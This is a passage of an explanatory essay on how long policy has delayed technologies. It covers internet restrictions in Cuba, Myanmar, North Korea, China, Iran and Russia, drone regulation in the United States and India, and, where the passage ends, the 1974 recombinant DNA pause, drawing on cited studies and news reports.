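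Iraq was the last Arab state to allow public internet access, in 2000. United Nations sanctions had made computers scarce, but Saddam Hussein's government also banned modems until 1999 and then charged $750 a year for a subscription. The Kurdish north, which he had not controlled since 1991, was under the same sanctions but had unrestricted access, so sanctions alone cannot explain why people in the south were offline. About a tenth of the customers in the north's internet cafés reportedly came from the south.

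### Cuba opened slowly and kept prices high

Cuba restricted computers and phones as well as internet access. In 2000 its government let a few public institutions use the web. Milner reports that fewer than 1% of Cubans had email accounts and that only half of those could reach the global internet. The state also limited who could buy a computer or a mobile phone line until 2008, and it did not offer mobile internet to the public until late 2018.

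Cuba did not catch up quickly after it lifted its limits on phones in 2008. It had 1.8 mobile subscriptions per 100 people in 2007, 5.5 in 2009 and 47.9 in 2018, according to the World Bank's *Mobile Cellular Subscriptions in Cuba*. A state monopoly still sold the service, and few Cubans could afford much of it. Gonzalez found in *Cuba's Internet Black Hole* that an hour on the web at a public Wi-Fi spot cost $2 around the start of 2016, when the average wage was $20 a month. An hour on the domestic network, which carried only local websites, cost $0.60. Just 3.4% of Cubans had internet at home in 2014.

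Official figures may understate Cuba's lag. They put 37.3% of Cubans online in 2015, about four years behind the Dominican Republic. Gonzalez reports that a slightly earlier count, of 25.7%, included people who used only the domestic network. If half of the users counted in 2015 used only that network, about 19% of Cubans could reach the global internet, and the lag was about eight years.

The American embargo and low wages held Cuba back, in addition to the Cuban government's own restrictions on the internet. The embargo made foreign equipment and connections harder to obtain and may explain part of the higher price of the global web, but it does not explain why Cuba limited sales of phones and computers to its own people. A reasonable guess for the delay around 2015 is two to six years. The range is wide mainly because the official count does not show how many people used only the domestic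 network.

Use then grew quickly, reaching 68% in 2019, although mobile internet had become available only at the end of 2018. The lag behind the Dominican Republic fell to about two years, but growth has since stopped. The official share was 71% in 2020, and DataReportal's *Digital 2026* found no change in the share online between October 2024 and October 2025.

### Myanmar caught up within a few years

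Myanmar's military government kept people off the telephone network by making SIM cards so expensive that few could buy one. In 2010 the country had only 1.2 mobile subscriptions per 100 people, according to the World Bank's *Mobile Cellular Subscriptions in Myanmar*. The government opened the market to foreign companies in 2013 and 2014, and subscriptions rose from 13.6 per 100 people in 2013 to 57.3 in 2014 and 98.2 in 2016. Some people had more than one SIM card, so fewer than 98% had a phone. Cuba took more than ten years to make a smaller gain.

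Internet use in Myanmar then began to catch up with that in neighbouring Laos. In 2010, 0.3% of people in Myanmar were online, a share that Laos had reached in 2002 or 2003, according to the World Bank's *Internet users for the Lao People's Democratic Republic*. By 2015 Myanmar had 10.9% online and was about three years behind Laos. In 2019 it was one or two years behind, depending on whether its share is taken as 30.6%, the original estimate, or 36.5%, the figure in the World Bank's *Internet users for Myanmar*.

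Comparing Myanmar with Laos may overstate the early lag, because when so few people are online, a small error in the number of users can change the result by years. Cambodia and Bangladesh, which were also poor, had more than 0.3% of their people online by about 2005, so Myanmar was about five years behind them in 2010.

Poverty cannot explain the jump in internet use in 2014, because incomes do not quadruple in a year. The effect of Western sanctions is harder to separate from that of Myanmar's own policy, since Western governments had begun easing sanctions shortly before the market opened. Before then, foreign telephone companies might have stayed away even if the generals had invited them. If sanctions account for about a year of the delay, Myanmar's own policy had probably delayed internet use by four to seven years as of 2010.

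Myanmar's lag behind Laos fell sharply in years, but the gap in the share of people online grew from about seven percentage points in 2010 to at least ten in 2019, because internet use was by then rising quickly in both countries. Between 2005 and 2019, the average inhabitant of Myanmar lost somewhat less than one year of internet use compared with the average inhabitant of Laos. About three-quarters of this loss came after 2010, since few people in Myanmar would have been online before then under any policy. Milner argues that slower adoption also reduces economic growth, but she does not estimate by how much.

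### North Korea is still closed

North Korea still keeps nearly everyone off the internet. The United Nations table lists 0.0% of people as online in 2000, 2005 and 2010, and has no figures after that. According to a note, the internet is not commercially available there, but the country has a local network.

The United Nations' group of least developed countries is a fairer comparison for North Korea than South Korea, which is far richer and had 44.7% of its people online by 2000. On average, the least developed countries had 0.7% of people online in 2005, 3.3% in 2010 and 31.2% in 2021, so they passed 1% in about 2006. If North Korea still has less than 1% of its people online, it is about 20 years behind them in reaching that level.

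Policy must explain nearly all of this lag. Sanctions make equipment harder to import, but North Korea already has enough computers and cables to run a domestic network. Most users just aren't allowed to connect to the rest of the world. Eritrea, which is also very poor and repressive, had 1.1% of its people online by 2015 and 21.7% by 2021. If North Korea had followed Eritrea's schedule, it would have passed 1% over a decade ago.

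## What did filtering and shutdowns hold back once people were online?

Unlike the governments of Cuba and North Korea, China's government let its people go online quickly. But it blocked many foreign websites, and Chinese ones took their place. The blocking hardly delayed search engines, messaging or online video as technologies, but it has kept most people off particular foreign services, such as Twitter, for up to 17 years so far, and away from much of the news those services carry. In 2025 and 2026 Iran and Russia went further by cutting or severely limiting connections, which took away access people already had.

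### How China split the internet

China had about 721 million internet users in 2016, according to an estimate cited in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018). That was about half the population, compared with a world average of 40% the year before. But in 2017 all ten of the most visited sites in China were domestic, compared with four in Hong Kong, five in Taiwan and three in South Korea. The government was blocking 161 of the world's 1,000 most popular sites, including Google, YouTube and Facebook, and nine of the top 20 news sites.

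The Chinese government cannot order a foreign newspaper to delete an article, so it blocks the newspaper's site in China with a filtering system known as the Great Firewall, which has operated since 2003. A foreign company needs official permission to run its service from inside China and must follow Chinese rules on censorship and data storage, and many choose to stay out. Chinese companies risk severe business and political penalties for what appears on their platforms, so they filter posts by keyword and delete banned material themselves. The state can therefore concentrate on a limited number of companies instead of hundreds of millions of users. Most users rarely run into a block, because a Chinese app already offers what they want.

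Blocking foreign sites also gave Chinese internet companies a huge home market without some of their strongest competitors. Brazil had also protected its computer makers from foreign competition, but their machines stayed years behind foreign ones. Chinese internet companies did better. TikTok, the international version of the Chinese video app Douyin, claimed more than a billion users by the end of 2023.

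### How many people get around the blocks?

A virtual private network (VPN) lets users reach blocked sites by routing their traffic through another place. ChinaFile's *Evading the Locknet* reports estimates that about 30% of Chinese internet users had a VPN in 2015 and 2018 and about 3% in 2022, after the government began a crackdown on VPNs in 2017. But Chen and Yang cite another survey from 2015, in which only about 5% of city residents were getting around the blocks. The two estimates for 2015 differ by a factor of six, so much of the apparent fall may come from differences in method.

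Leaked documents provide some direct measurements. Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells censorship equipment, monitored internet traffic in Xinjiang in 2022 and 2023. Batke and Edelson (2026), in *Behind the Great Firewall*, analysed its weekly reports on two of the region's three main carriers from January to July 2023. Just over 4% of the traffic crossing the region's borders went to or came from another country. The foreign apps that Geedge tracked, including WhatsApp, Google and Twitter, usually made up less than 1% of that foreign traffic. The top five domestic apps had 25 times as many users as the top five foreign ones and carried 1,000 times as much data.

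Batke and Edelson estimate that at least 0.4% of people in Xinjiang used a VPN on a given day, based on the number of internet addresses that contacted Google. They estimate that the true share was in the low single digits, with an upper limit based on the 4% of traffic that was foreign. Both limits are uncertain. Most of the connections to Google carried too little data to load a page, so fewer people may have succeeded. People who use a VPN only occasionally send most of their traffic to domestic sites, so more than 4% of people could have produced the foreign traffic.

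Xinjiang is also the most heavily policed region in China, and the authorities there have sent people to detention camps for having WhatsApp on their phones. Batke and Edelson think VPN use elsewhere could be two or three times as high, which would probably still be below 10%. For three weeks around the start of June 2023, WhatsApp somehow became easier to reach in Xinjiang. The number of users rose by several orders of magnitude, which suggests many more people would use foreign apps if they could.

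### What Beijing students did with free access

Few people use VPNs, either because the blocks are hard to get around or because people don't much want what is blocked. To test the second explanation, Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two Beijing universities in November 2015, most of them at one of the best in the country. They set aside 331 students who already used a tool to get around censorship. They gave about two-thirds of the rest, chosen at random, a free 18-month subscription to a fast, reliable tool that normally cost $25 a month.

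Chen and Yang also encouraged a random two-thirds of the students, whether or not they had access, to read foreign news. These students received newsletters about blocked news sites for two months, then took quizzes for another two months that paid $2.50 for a correct answer. They could find the answers on the front page of the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*.

Only 55% of the students who received access to the tool without encouragement activated it. The delivery method did not explain the low rate, since 86% of students who won a subscription to a Chinese video service activated theirs within a week. Regular users of the tool spent 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Fewer than 5% of them regularly read foreign news.

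Encouragement raised the activation rate by 14 percentage points. The newsletters did little to increase reading, but during the quizzes, students who had activated the tool spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the *Times* site. The effect continued after the payments ended in March 2016. From then until April 2017, encouraged students with access spent 3.4 more minutes a week on the site than students with access alone, counting those who never activated the tool. Paying American subscribers averaged 12.9 minutes.

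When the free subscriptions ran out, Chen and Yang offered to renew them for $4.50 a month. About 23% of the encouraged students paid, compared with less than 1% of students who had never had access. Nearly 21% of the students who had received access without encouragement also intended to keep it, although almost none of them read foreign news, so news was not the only attraction.

Chen and Yang conclude that students had underestimated how much they would learn from foreign news. They doubt that fear was the main obstacle, because a few dollars were enough to overcome it. They also point out that 77% of the men and 62% of the women had used the tool to view pornography, even though they knew it logged their activity. This argument is weaker, since students may worry more about a record of reading banned news than of viewing pornography.

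The results apply best to people who have not yet looked for a way around the blocks. Students who already had a tool for this were not part of the main experiment, so the results leave out those with the strongest demand. They made up 22% of participants at the elite university and 3.4% at the other. About 24% of participants dropped out before the final survey, though at similar rates in all groups.

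Reading foreign news changed what students thought and planned. Those with both access and encouragement trusted the central government 21% less than other students did. They were also 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, from a base of 21.1%. But knowledge spread slowly. A student whose roommate read foreign news and knew about a censored event was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too. Chen and Yang calculated that censorship would survive even if many more students got free access, but that encouraging all of them to read foreign news could undermine it.

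### Why a sudden block can backfire

When a state blocks a service people already use, many of them may find a way around the block. The political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts (2018) studied what happened when China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong. Among users whose public posts were tagged with a location in mainland China, the number posting each day fell by almost half, but 53% carried on, which they could do only with a VPN or a similar tool. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China. Hobbs and Roberts estimated very roughly that 8 million to 16 million people got around the block to keep using Instagram.

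When China blocked Instagram in 2014, some users got VPNs to keep using it, which also let them reach other sites the government had blocked. New Twitter accounts in mainland China rose by more than 600% on the day of the block. Most of the new users followed entertainers and athletes, but within days they were mentioning the Hong Kong protests about as often as established users. Views of blocked Wikipedia pages also jumped, including pages on the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect, because people who only wanted Instagram back also gained access to political material.

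The gateway effect should be strongest when a block is sudden, the service is hard to replace and the risk of punishment is low. Chen and Yang studied the opposite situation, in which students had lived for years without foreign news sites and had domestic ones to read instead. The two results are therefore consistent. A government can fairly easily keep people away from a service they have never relied on, but it is harder to take away one they use every day.

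A crisis can also increase demand for censored information even when the state blocks nothing new. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* that people who followed the pandemic closely also came across unrelated political information.

Chinese officials seem to have understood the advantage of moving gradually. They slowed Google down for years after a dispute in 2010 and blocked it completely only in 2014, which gave people time to switch to Chinese services. After the Instagram block, they made VPNs harder to use by disrupting them from November 2014 and strengthening the firewall the following January. Chinascope's *Documents on China’s Crackdown on Cross-Border Internet Access and VPN Use* (2026) uses leaked or reported documents to describe a new campaign in April 2026.

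### What the blocks cost China

Chinese companies that trade abroad or write software need foreign services, and the government lets businesses use state-approved VPNs, which work reliably but allow officials to see which sites employees visit. Batke and Edelson think the purpose is to avoid holding back the economy. Chen and Yang suggest that the government left many unapproved VPNs alone during their experiment for a similar reason.

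The exemption probably shifts the burden to people without an employer who can arrange access. Google Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, is blocked, so a student or independent researcher has to find an unapproved tool or do without it. Soviet scientists faced a similar problem when they needed a director's signature to copy an article, although Chinese researchers have far better domestic alternatives.

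### Iran's blackouts of 2026

Iran had long blocked many foreign sites, but VPNs were part of daily life for most social media users, according to DW's *Iran turns internet back on, but old restrictions remain* (2026). This fits the gateway effect, since many Iranians were already using WhatsApp and Instagram when the government disrupted both after the 2022 protests. However, VPNs don't work during a shutdown that cuts all foreign connections.

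Iran's first blackout of 2026 began on 8 January, during a deadly crackdown on nationwide protests. The Australian broadcaster SBS (2026) reported that it lasted 20 days, while New Lines Magazine's *Iran’s Internet Blackout Was Decades in the Making* gives about seven. The second began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and lasted until 26 May. The monitoring group NetBlocks counted 2,093 hours of near-total isolation, the longest nationwide shutdown in modern history. If SBS is right about January, Iranians were cut off for 108 of the year's first 146 days. United24 Media's *Russia cuts the internet more than any country on Earth in 2025* reports only 170 hours of shutdowns in Iran in all of 2025.

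During the blackout, Iran's authorities kept a slow domestic network running, with basic services, state-controlled news and approved messaging. They also sold a package called "Internet Pro" to selected groups, including members of the Chamber of Commerce, technology companies and vetted merchants. Most small traders didn't have this option. DW reports that the blackout destroyed many online businesses run by women, some of whom had supported their families by selling dried fruit or handmade clothes from small towns and villages.

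UPI's *Iran's Internet restored for some after 88 days of blackout* reports that thousands of people lost their jobs. Babel's *Iran begins restoring internet access after record 2093-hour blackout* reports that up to five million jobs depend on the internet and that losses could exceed $6 million a day, or about $530 million over the 88 days. This estimate looks low, since it is only $1.20 a day for each of those jobs. The war was also closing businesses and disrupting trade, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the blackout.

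Internet access in Iran did not return to normal in May. In June, connections were still very slow, many apps remained restricted, and the VPNs that people had relied on either no longer worked or were too expensive, according to ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026).

### Russia's white lists

Russia has mostly limited connections instead of cutting the whole country off. Disruptions spread from May 2025, and Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* counts 57 shutdowns in Russia that year. In one, the authorities let through only about the first 16 kilobytes of many Western websites, so the connection appeared to work but most modern pages would not load.

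In 2026 the usual method was the white list, a short list of approved sites that stay available on mobile phones when everything else is shut off. More than 60% of mobile internet sessions between January and June took place under such restrictions, according to CNews' *Вместо миллиарда сайтов доступны несколько десятков* ("Instead of a billion sites, a few dozen are available", 2026). At the end of October, mainly white-listed sites were available in central Moscow during two summits that President Putin attended. BFM.ru expected the restriction to last three days (*В центре Москвы — трехдневные ограничения интернета*, 2026).

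Russians responded by using their phones less. Mobile traffic fell by as much as 40% in some regions in the first half of 2026, according to CNews' *Россияне массово отказываются от мобильного интернета* (2026). Operators expected a national decline of 5 to 10% by the end of the year (Telecompaper, *Mobile data traffic falls in Russia after internet restrictions*). Euronews' *Russia's internet shutdowns push state firms back to landlines* (2026) reported that some state companies went back to landline telephones. A count of Russians online would miss most of this loss, because people still have phones and subscriptions but can do less with them.

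### How much does a shutdown cost?

Top10VPN estimates that shutdowns cost the world $19.7 billion in 2025, including $11.9 billion in Russia, or roughly half a percent of the country's yearly output. The site reviews VPNs, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its figures come from NetBlocks' *Cost of Shutdown Tool*, which builds on a formula from the Brookings Institution, an American research group. The formula combines the length of a shutdown with the size of the digital economy and the share of people online, then adds a multiplier for losses elsewhere.

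This method is easy to apply but does not measure what happened to sales or wages. Some customers buy a day or a week later, so not every missed sale is a permanent loss. The tool's last listed update, in November 2021, used economic data from 2020. About $3.7 billion of the Russian total comes from the 16-kilobyte limit. Top10VPN treated the limit as an outage of the affected platforms and called this a high-level approximation.

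Estimates of losses from internet restrictions also depend on the rules for counting them. Top10VPN estimated that Russia lost $21.6 billion in 2022, mainly because of new bans on social networks. It stops counting a ban after a year because it assumes users have moved to other platforms by then. Its estimate for 2023 was only $4 billion, although the bans were still in force.

In *Net Loss*, Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem (2024) criticised such formulas for ignoring other causes of economic decline, such as the unrest that often leads to a shutdown. They used data on 92 countries to predict shutdowns from conflicts, elections and earlier shutdowns, and compared the predictions with economic results. They found that each extra day of shutdown was associated with an average loss of $86.58 per person. That cannot be right for a poor country such as India, whose entire output in 2021 was only about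 $20 per person per day, even after adjusting for its low prices.

A later version of the method gives a far smaller answer. The calculator of the Internet Society (2025), where Tagat and colleagues work, uses a formula that amounts to:

loss = c × (GDP / 365) × days × s

Here c is the estimated effect of a day of shutdown, and s is the share of that year's shutdowns that were of the same type. The worked example is a ten-day total shutdown in India in 2021, with c = 0.00085 and s = 0.35. The loss is $83 million, or 0.03% of what India produced in ten days. At $86.58 per person per day, the same shutdown would have cost about $1.2 trillion.

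The calculator's figure is probably much too low for a total shutdown. Multiplying by s is hard to justify, because the damage from one shutdown does not depend on how common that type was during the year. The statistical model also assumes that elections affect the economy only by making shutdowns more likely, but investors may hold back before an election even without a shutdown. Because the methods differ so much, the lost jobs in Iran and the fall in Russian mobile traffic are better evidence of harm than any of the dollar totals.

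### How long was the delay?

China's filtering caused almost no delay in what people could do online, because Chinese companies offered their own search engines, messaging and video. The delay for a particular foreign service lasts as long as the block. China has blocked Twitter since 2009. Hobbs and Roberts estimated that in 2014, the share of internet users on Twitter each day was about 65 times as high in Hong Kong as on the mainland. Hong Kong is richer and more international, so the block does not explain the whole difference, but it clearly kept most potential users away.

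News of political events can also take years to reach people. In April 2017, students with access and encouragement were 42% more likely than others to have heard of recent protests in Greater China, such as those in Hong Kong in 2014. Many students at top universities therefore had not heard of a major event more than two years after it happened, even though they used the internet every day.

Shutdowns interrupt the use of a technology that has already spread. They also give governments a reason to hold back satellite internet, which bypasses the cables and towers that governments control. In September 2026 an Iranian deputy minister said that if Starlink, the American satellite service, became widespread, the state would have to cut off electricity instead of the internet in a crisis (Digital Impact Lab (2026), in *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*).

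## How much have bans delayed the use of drones?

Small drones fit in a suitcase, like the Starlink terminals that worry Iran's government, so governments that want to control them have to watch many owners instead of a few transmitters. Farmers, filmmakers, police forces and armies use similar drones, most of them made by a few large companies. ASIS International's *DJI Ban Ramifications in United States* puts the Chinese company DJI's share of the world market at 70% in 2024.

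American rules probably delayed ordinary commercial use of drones by two to three years, and Indian rules by two to five. Hobbyists in both countries kept flying, legally in the United States and illegally in India. Since December 2025 the United States has also kept out most new foreign models. That policy has raised costs for police forces, but it is too recent to have delayed drone use by more than about a year.

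### American businesses waited for permission

Until September 2014 almost no American company could legally fly a drone for business, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) held drones to requirements written for crewed aircraft. Hobbyists could fly the same machines, so a drone owner could legally photograph a house for fun but not for an estate agent, and someone watching from the ground could not tell the two flights apart.

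The FAA then began to exempt companies one at a time under Section 333 of a 2012 law. According to Know Before You Fly, a safety campaign, this was the only way for businesses to get around the requirements. Aviation Week reported that by late March 2015 the agency had granted 69 exemptions and had 771 petitions waiting. The agency simplified the process, and the total reached 1,008 on 4 August, according to its announcement in AviationPros, *It’s (a) Grand! FAA Passes 1,000 UAS Section 333* (2015). The number had doubled about every five weeks, which suggests that paperwork had held companies back more than a lack of interest had.

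Even the faster process could not keep up with the petitions. Monthly approvals peaked at 419 in October 2015, according to an analysis by the industry group AUVSI reported in Precision Farming Dealer. The FAA eventually received more than 15,000 petitions and had approved about 4,600 of them when the analysis appeared. At 419 a month, approving the other 10,400 would have taken about two more years.

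About 90% of the exempted companies in the analysis earned less than $1 million a year. Nearly half of the first 1,000 exemptions were for photography and film, and about a fifth were for farming, according to UAS Vision. Applicants also needed a pilot's licence, which was a large requirement for a small business such as a wedding photographer's.

Few drones were flying under these exemptions at first. Mortimer (2015), in *One year of 333 commercial RPAS exemptions*, counted 1,595 registered small drones on 18 October 2015, fewer than the number of exemptions. He suggested that registration was slow or that people were collecting exemptions while they could. The number of exemptions therefore overstates how many companies were flying. The FAA's *Section 333 Authorizations Granted* lists 5,541 exemptions in all.

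General rules, known as Part 107, replaced this system for most companies on 29 August 2016. A business that followed them no longer needed its own exemption.

Ireland's aviation authority published safety requirements and an application form for drone operators in May 2012, 28 months before the first American exemptions. Irish companies also needed individual permission, so the fair comparison is with the American exemptions of 2014, not the general rules of 2016. This comparison suggests that the first legal American users started a little over two years late.

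Small companies that could not get an exemption waited almost two years longer, though some might also have had to wait under a system like Ireland's. Cheap camera drones became common only from about 2013, so ordinary companies could have been delayed by at most roughly three and a half years. Two to three years is a reasonable estimate, but one small country is weak evidence for it.

### India banned flying but not buying

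India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), went further than the FAA and banned hobbyists as well as companies from flying drones. In its notice of 7 October 2014, *Use of Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV)/ Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)*, the DGCA acknowledged that drones had many civil uses but called them a safety issue and a security threat. It also noted that the International Civil Aviation Organization had not yet published standards for them. No private person or organisation could launch a drone for any purpose until India had rules of its own.

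The ban applied to flights, so Indians could still get drones. Mahesh Sharma, a junior aviation minister, told parliament that the country's aircraft rules did not cover the sale or purchase of drones (Sharma). Customs officers had no instructions to stop imports until 1 April 2016, almost 18 months after the notice. By then travellers had brought in an unknown number of drones in their checked baggage, according to Carnegie Endowment (2016), which called the ban unenforceable. No agency had orders to enforce it or an agreed method of stopping a drone in the air.

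ORF's *India's attempts at regulating civilian UAVs* (2016) likewise found that people had continued to import and fly drones. No one knows how many of these flights there were, so the delay for hobbyists can't be calculated, but it was probably short for anyone willing to break the rule. The ban mattered more to companies because they advertise their services and sign contracts. The Carnegie Endowment thought it very risky to make or operate drones in a country with such unclear rules.

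India's DGCA published draft rules in April 2016, but NDTV reported that the aviation ministry then had to wait for the Home Ministry's views. The final rules took effect on 1 December 2018, a little over four years after the ban and 27 months after the American general rules. India replaced them with the more liberal Drone Rules in 2021.

A law-abiding Indian company therefore lost two to four years if it could work under the 2018 rules, and about five if it needed the 2021 rules. The two-year estimate assumes that without the ban, India would have adopted general rules when the United States did. It might have taken longer, since its regulator was waiting for international standards, but it might also have left private flights unregulated in the meantime.

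Smuggling continued after the ban ended. The 2021 rules let owners generate registration numbers for their drones themselves. In August 2025 the DGCA began cancelling registrations because some owners had used this system to register illegally imported drones with false declarations (DGCA's *Initiation of Proceedings for Cancellation of Registration of Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* (2025)).

### Keeping out foreign drones

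The early American and Indian rules limited what people could do with any drone, while more recent American rules limit which companies can supply one. A farmer who cannot buy a Chinese drone can still use another company's if a suitable model is available at an affordable price. The delay therefore depends on how good the substitutes are, as it did when Brazil excluded foreign computers.

Congress first barred the military from using certain foreign drones, and in 2020 the Pentagon started a list of approved models, the Blue UAS list (Morgan Lewis, 2026). On 22 December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) extended the restrictions to the civilian market when it stopped authorising new foreign-made drones and critical components. Most wireless devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell them.

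Drone models that were already authorised could stay on sale, and owners could keep flying them, according to an FCC (2025) fact sheet. An analysis on Mondaq concluded that the immediate disruption might therefore be smaller than it first appeared. The table shows the main steps.

| Date | Measure | What stayed legal |
|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2025 | No authorisation for new foreign-made models | Selling and flying existing models |
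| 7 January 2026 | Exemptions for drones on the Blue UAS list and those that count as American-made | New models in both groups, at first until 1 January 2027 |
| 18 March 2026 | First exemptions for individual foreign-made products | New models of the approved products |
| 17 July 2026 (proposal) | No more imports or sales of existing models from nine companies | Flying drones already owned |
| 21 July 2026 | Exemptions for the Blue UAS list and American-made drones extended | New models in both groups until 1 January 2028 |
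| 21 July 2026 (proposal) | No more imports or sales of foreign "military-grade" types | Flying drones already owned; sales to the federal government |

To count as American-made, a drone must be assembled in the United States, and at least 65% of its components by value must be produced there. Foreign-made toy drones are also exempt. An FCC (2026) notice lists 15 drone companies that had received conditional approvals by 21 July. These approvals have no end date, but each company must carry out a plan to move production to the United States.

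Pillsbury explains that the restriction covers DJI and its Chinese competitor Autel wherever they build their drones, so they cannot escape it by moving production. The policy therefore bans these two companies as suppliers, while it comes closer to demanding that other foreign manufacturers relocate. Badgi (2026) describes in *The FCC Covered List* how the list has grown from particular high-risk suppliers to entire categories of foreign technology. The rule on drones names no country, but Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) reports that it is widely understood to target China.

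DJI is fighting the restrictions in court. In its petition of February 2026, DJI (2026) argues that the FCC exceeded its authority, skipped required procedures and violated the Fifth Amendment. The company has had some success in a separate case about a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies. Godoy and Freifeld (2026), in *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist*, reported that in August an appeals court ordered a lower court to reconsider DJI's place on that list. The appeals court found no publicly stated reason to believe that DJI contributes to China's defence industry.

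The FCC's rule freezes DJI's American range at the models authorised by December 2025. A year after that date, American buyers can be at most about a year behind foreign buyers in getting the company's newest drones. The lag will grow by a year for each year the rule stays, unless other manufacturers offer equally good models. The original restrictions would also have eventually stopped software updates, which could have made existing drones less secure. In May 2026 the FCC extended its permission for updates until 2029, according to DroneXL (2026), a trade news site.

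### Prices and police drones

Florida restricted Chinese drones before the FCC did, but only for public bodies. From 2023, its police and other government agencies could use only approved models. The sheriff's office in Lee County calculated that the law made 38 of its 41 drones obsolete (WGCU 2023). It expected to pay $15,000 to replace each small drone and $50,000 to $65,000 for each medium-sized one. If all 38 had been small, replacing them would have cost $570,000.

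Other agencies in Florida flew fewer drones. Broward County's sheriff grounded 63 DJI drones worth $300,000 and replaced them with only three approved ones, according to DroneXL (2025). The grounded drones were worth about $4,800 each, whereas the town of Port Richey paid $25,000 each for its new American drones. The restriction did not necessarily raise the price of an equivalent drone fivefold, because the models differ and used drones are worth less than they cost new.

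A Florida state senator said that American manufacturers had doubled their prices in recent months. Orange County had less trouble than Broward and replaced 16 DJI drones with 18 American ones, at a likely cost of $200,000 to $450,000. The difference between the two counties suggests that the effect of a supplier ban on public services depends heavily on whether someone pays for the replacements. North Dakota passed legislation in 2025 to let its agencies replace more than 300 DJI drones, the Los Angeles Times reported.

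Police1's *Leading beyond the DJI drone debate* estimates that public safety agencies nationwide have roughly 25,000 DJI drones. Replacing them all at $15,000 to $25,000 each would cost $375 million to $625 million, but the FCC's rule lets agencies fly their old drones until they wear out. Even so, *U.S. restrictions on Chinese drones are leaving police departments in the lurch* (Diaz, 2026) reported in October that the restrictions were raising costs for police forces already short of money.

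Police use of drones was growing quickly in the meantime. Many departments now send a drone to an emergency before officers arrive, which requires an FAA waiver. The agency granted 976 of these waivers between 2018 and April 2025, when it sped up the process. It granted more than that in the next ten months (*Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country*), raising the monthly rate at least eightfold.

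Most of those ten months came before the FCC's decision, and a department with a waiver may not yet have a drone. Still, the increase suggests that flight rules had limited this use more than the supply of drones had.

The FCC says its policy is also building an American industry. Drone companies and related manufacturers in the United States have received more than $4 billion in investment since December 2025, according to an FCC (2026) fact sheet. The fact sheet does not estimate how much they would have received without the policy, and military orders could account for some of the investment. The agency has also begun proceedings against Odyssey Robot, which it accuses of falsely claiming to make its drone in the United States. This was its first such case against a drone company.

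### How military need changed the rules

India made an exception for its armed forces from the start. While private flights were illegal, companies could still make military drones under licence, as defence minister Manohar Parrikar told parliament (Parrikar).

The war in Ukraine has since given governments a stronger reason to want their own drone factories. Both armies use cheap drones in enormous numbers, many built with Chinese parts. A country that buys most of its drones from a possible enemy could lose its supply when a war begins.

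The American government has responded by loosening its rules on flying drones and restricting imports of foreign ones. Inside Unmanned Systems' *FCC Widens Drone Crackdown* traces the import restrictions to two executive orders of June 2025, one of them titled "Unleashing American Drone Dominance". Acemoglu and Robinson's argument that a foreign threat makes rulers less willing to block a technology fits the looser flight rules but not the import restrictions, which sacrifice some drone use now in the hope of a larger domestic supply later.

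Farmers and firefighters could bear much of that sacrifice, because they often need the same drone features as armies. The FCC's proposed list of "military-grade" types includes drones with thermal cameras, which can find a missing person at night, and drones with laser sensors, which surveyors use to map land. It also includes drones that spray pesticides and any drone weighing 55 pounds (25 kg) or more. In August 2026 an association of public safety drone users and an industry group asked for more time to comment on the proposal, according to an FCC (2026) order.

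Chinese farmers treated about 30 times as much land by drone in 2025 as American farmers did, counting repeat treatments, although the two countries have similar amounts of farmland. Most of that gap existed before import restrictions began, so the restrictions cannot have caused much of it. Large American farms also have tractors and crewed aircraft that do the same job. But the nine companies in the other July proposal include XAG, a Chinese maker of farm drones, as sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026) explains. If the FCC adopts both proposals, American farmers will have fewer drones to choose from. The exception for federal purchases would not help farmers or local police and fire departments.

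## How long have restrictions held back genetic technologies?

Rich democracies have placed some of their longest restrictions on any useful technology on genetic technologies. American farmers took up genetically modified crops in the late 1990s. More than 25 years later, most European farmers still do not grow them, and policy caused most of that delay. Doctors have almost never tried to make changes to human DNA that children inherit. Laboratory research has been much harder to hold back. A worldwide pause in gene-splicing experiments in 1974 and the rules that followed probably delayed research by two to three years at most, and American limits on stem cell funding set the country's researchers back by about as much.

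### The recombinant DNA pause

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1973 American scientists put genes for resisting the antibiotic tetracycline into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and the genes kept working as the bacteria multiplied. Some biologists worried that such experiments could create a new germ or spread cancer genes. On 26 July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that most worried the group. These would have given bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. The pause was voluntary, but scientists universally observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

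The pause lasted seven months for most of this work. The Asilomar conference centre in California hosted a meeting of 155 people from 24 to 27 February 1975. An overwhelming majority voted by show of hands for most of the research to go ahead under safe conditions, as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues recount in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*.

The participants at Asilomar agreed to resume the experiments, which nobody had shown to be harmless, because they had a way to work without knowing the exact risk. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sets it out in detail. Each experiment would get a level of containment that matched its estimated danger. At the lowest level, scientists would wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench. At the highest, they would work behind air locks and shower on the way out.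 They would also use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would matter less. A few experiments remained off limits, including those with DNA from highly dangerous germs and those that grew more than ten litres of bacteria able to make a harmful product.

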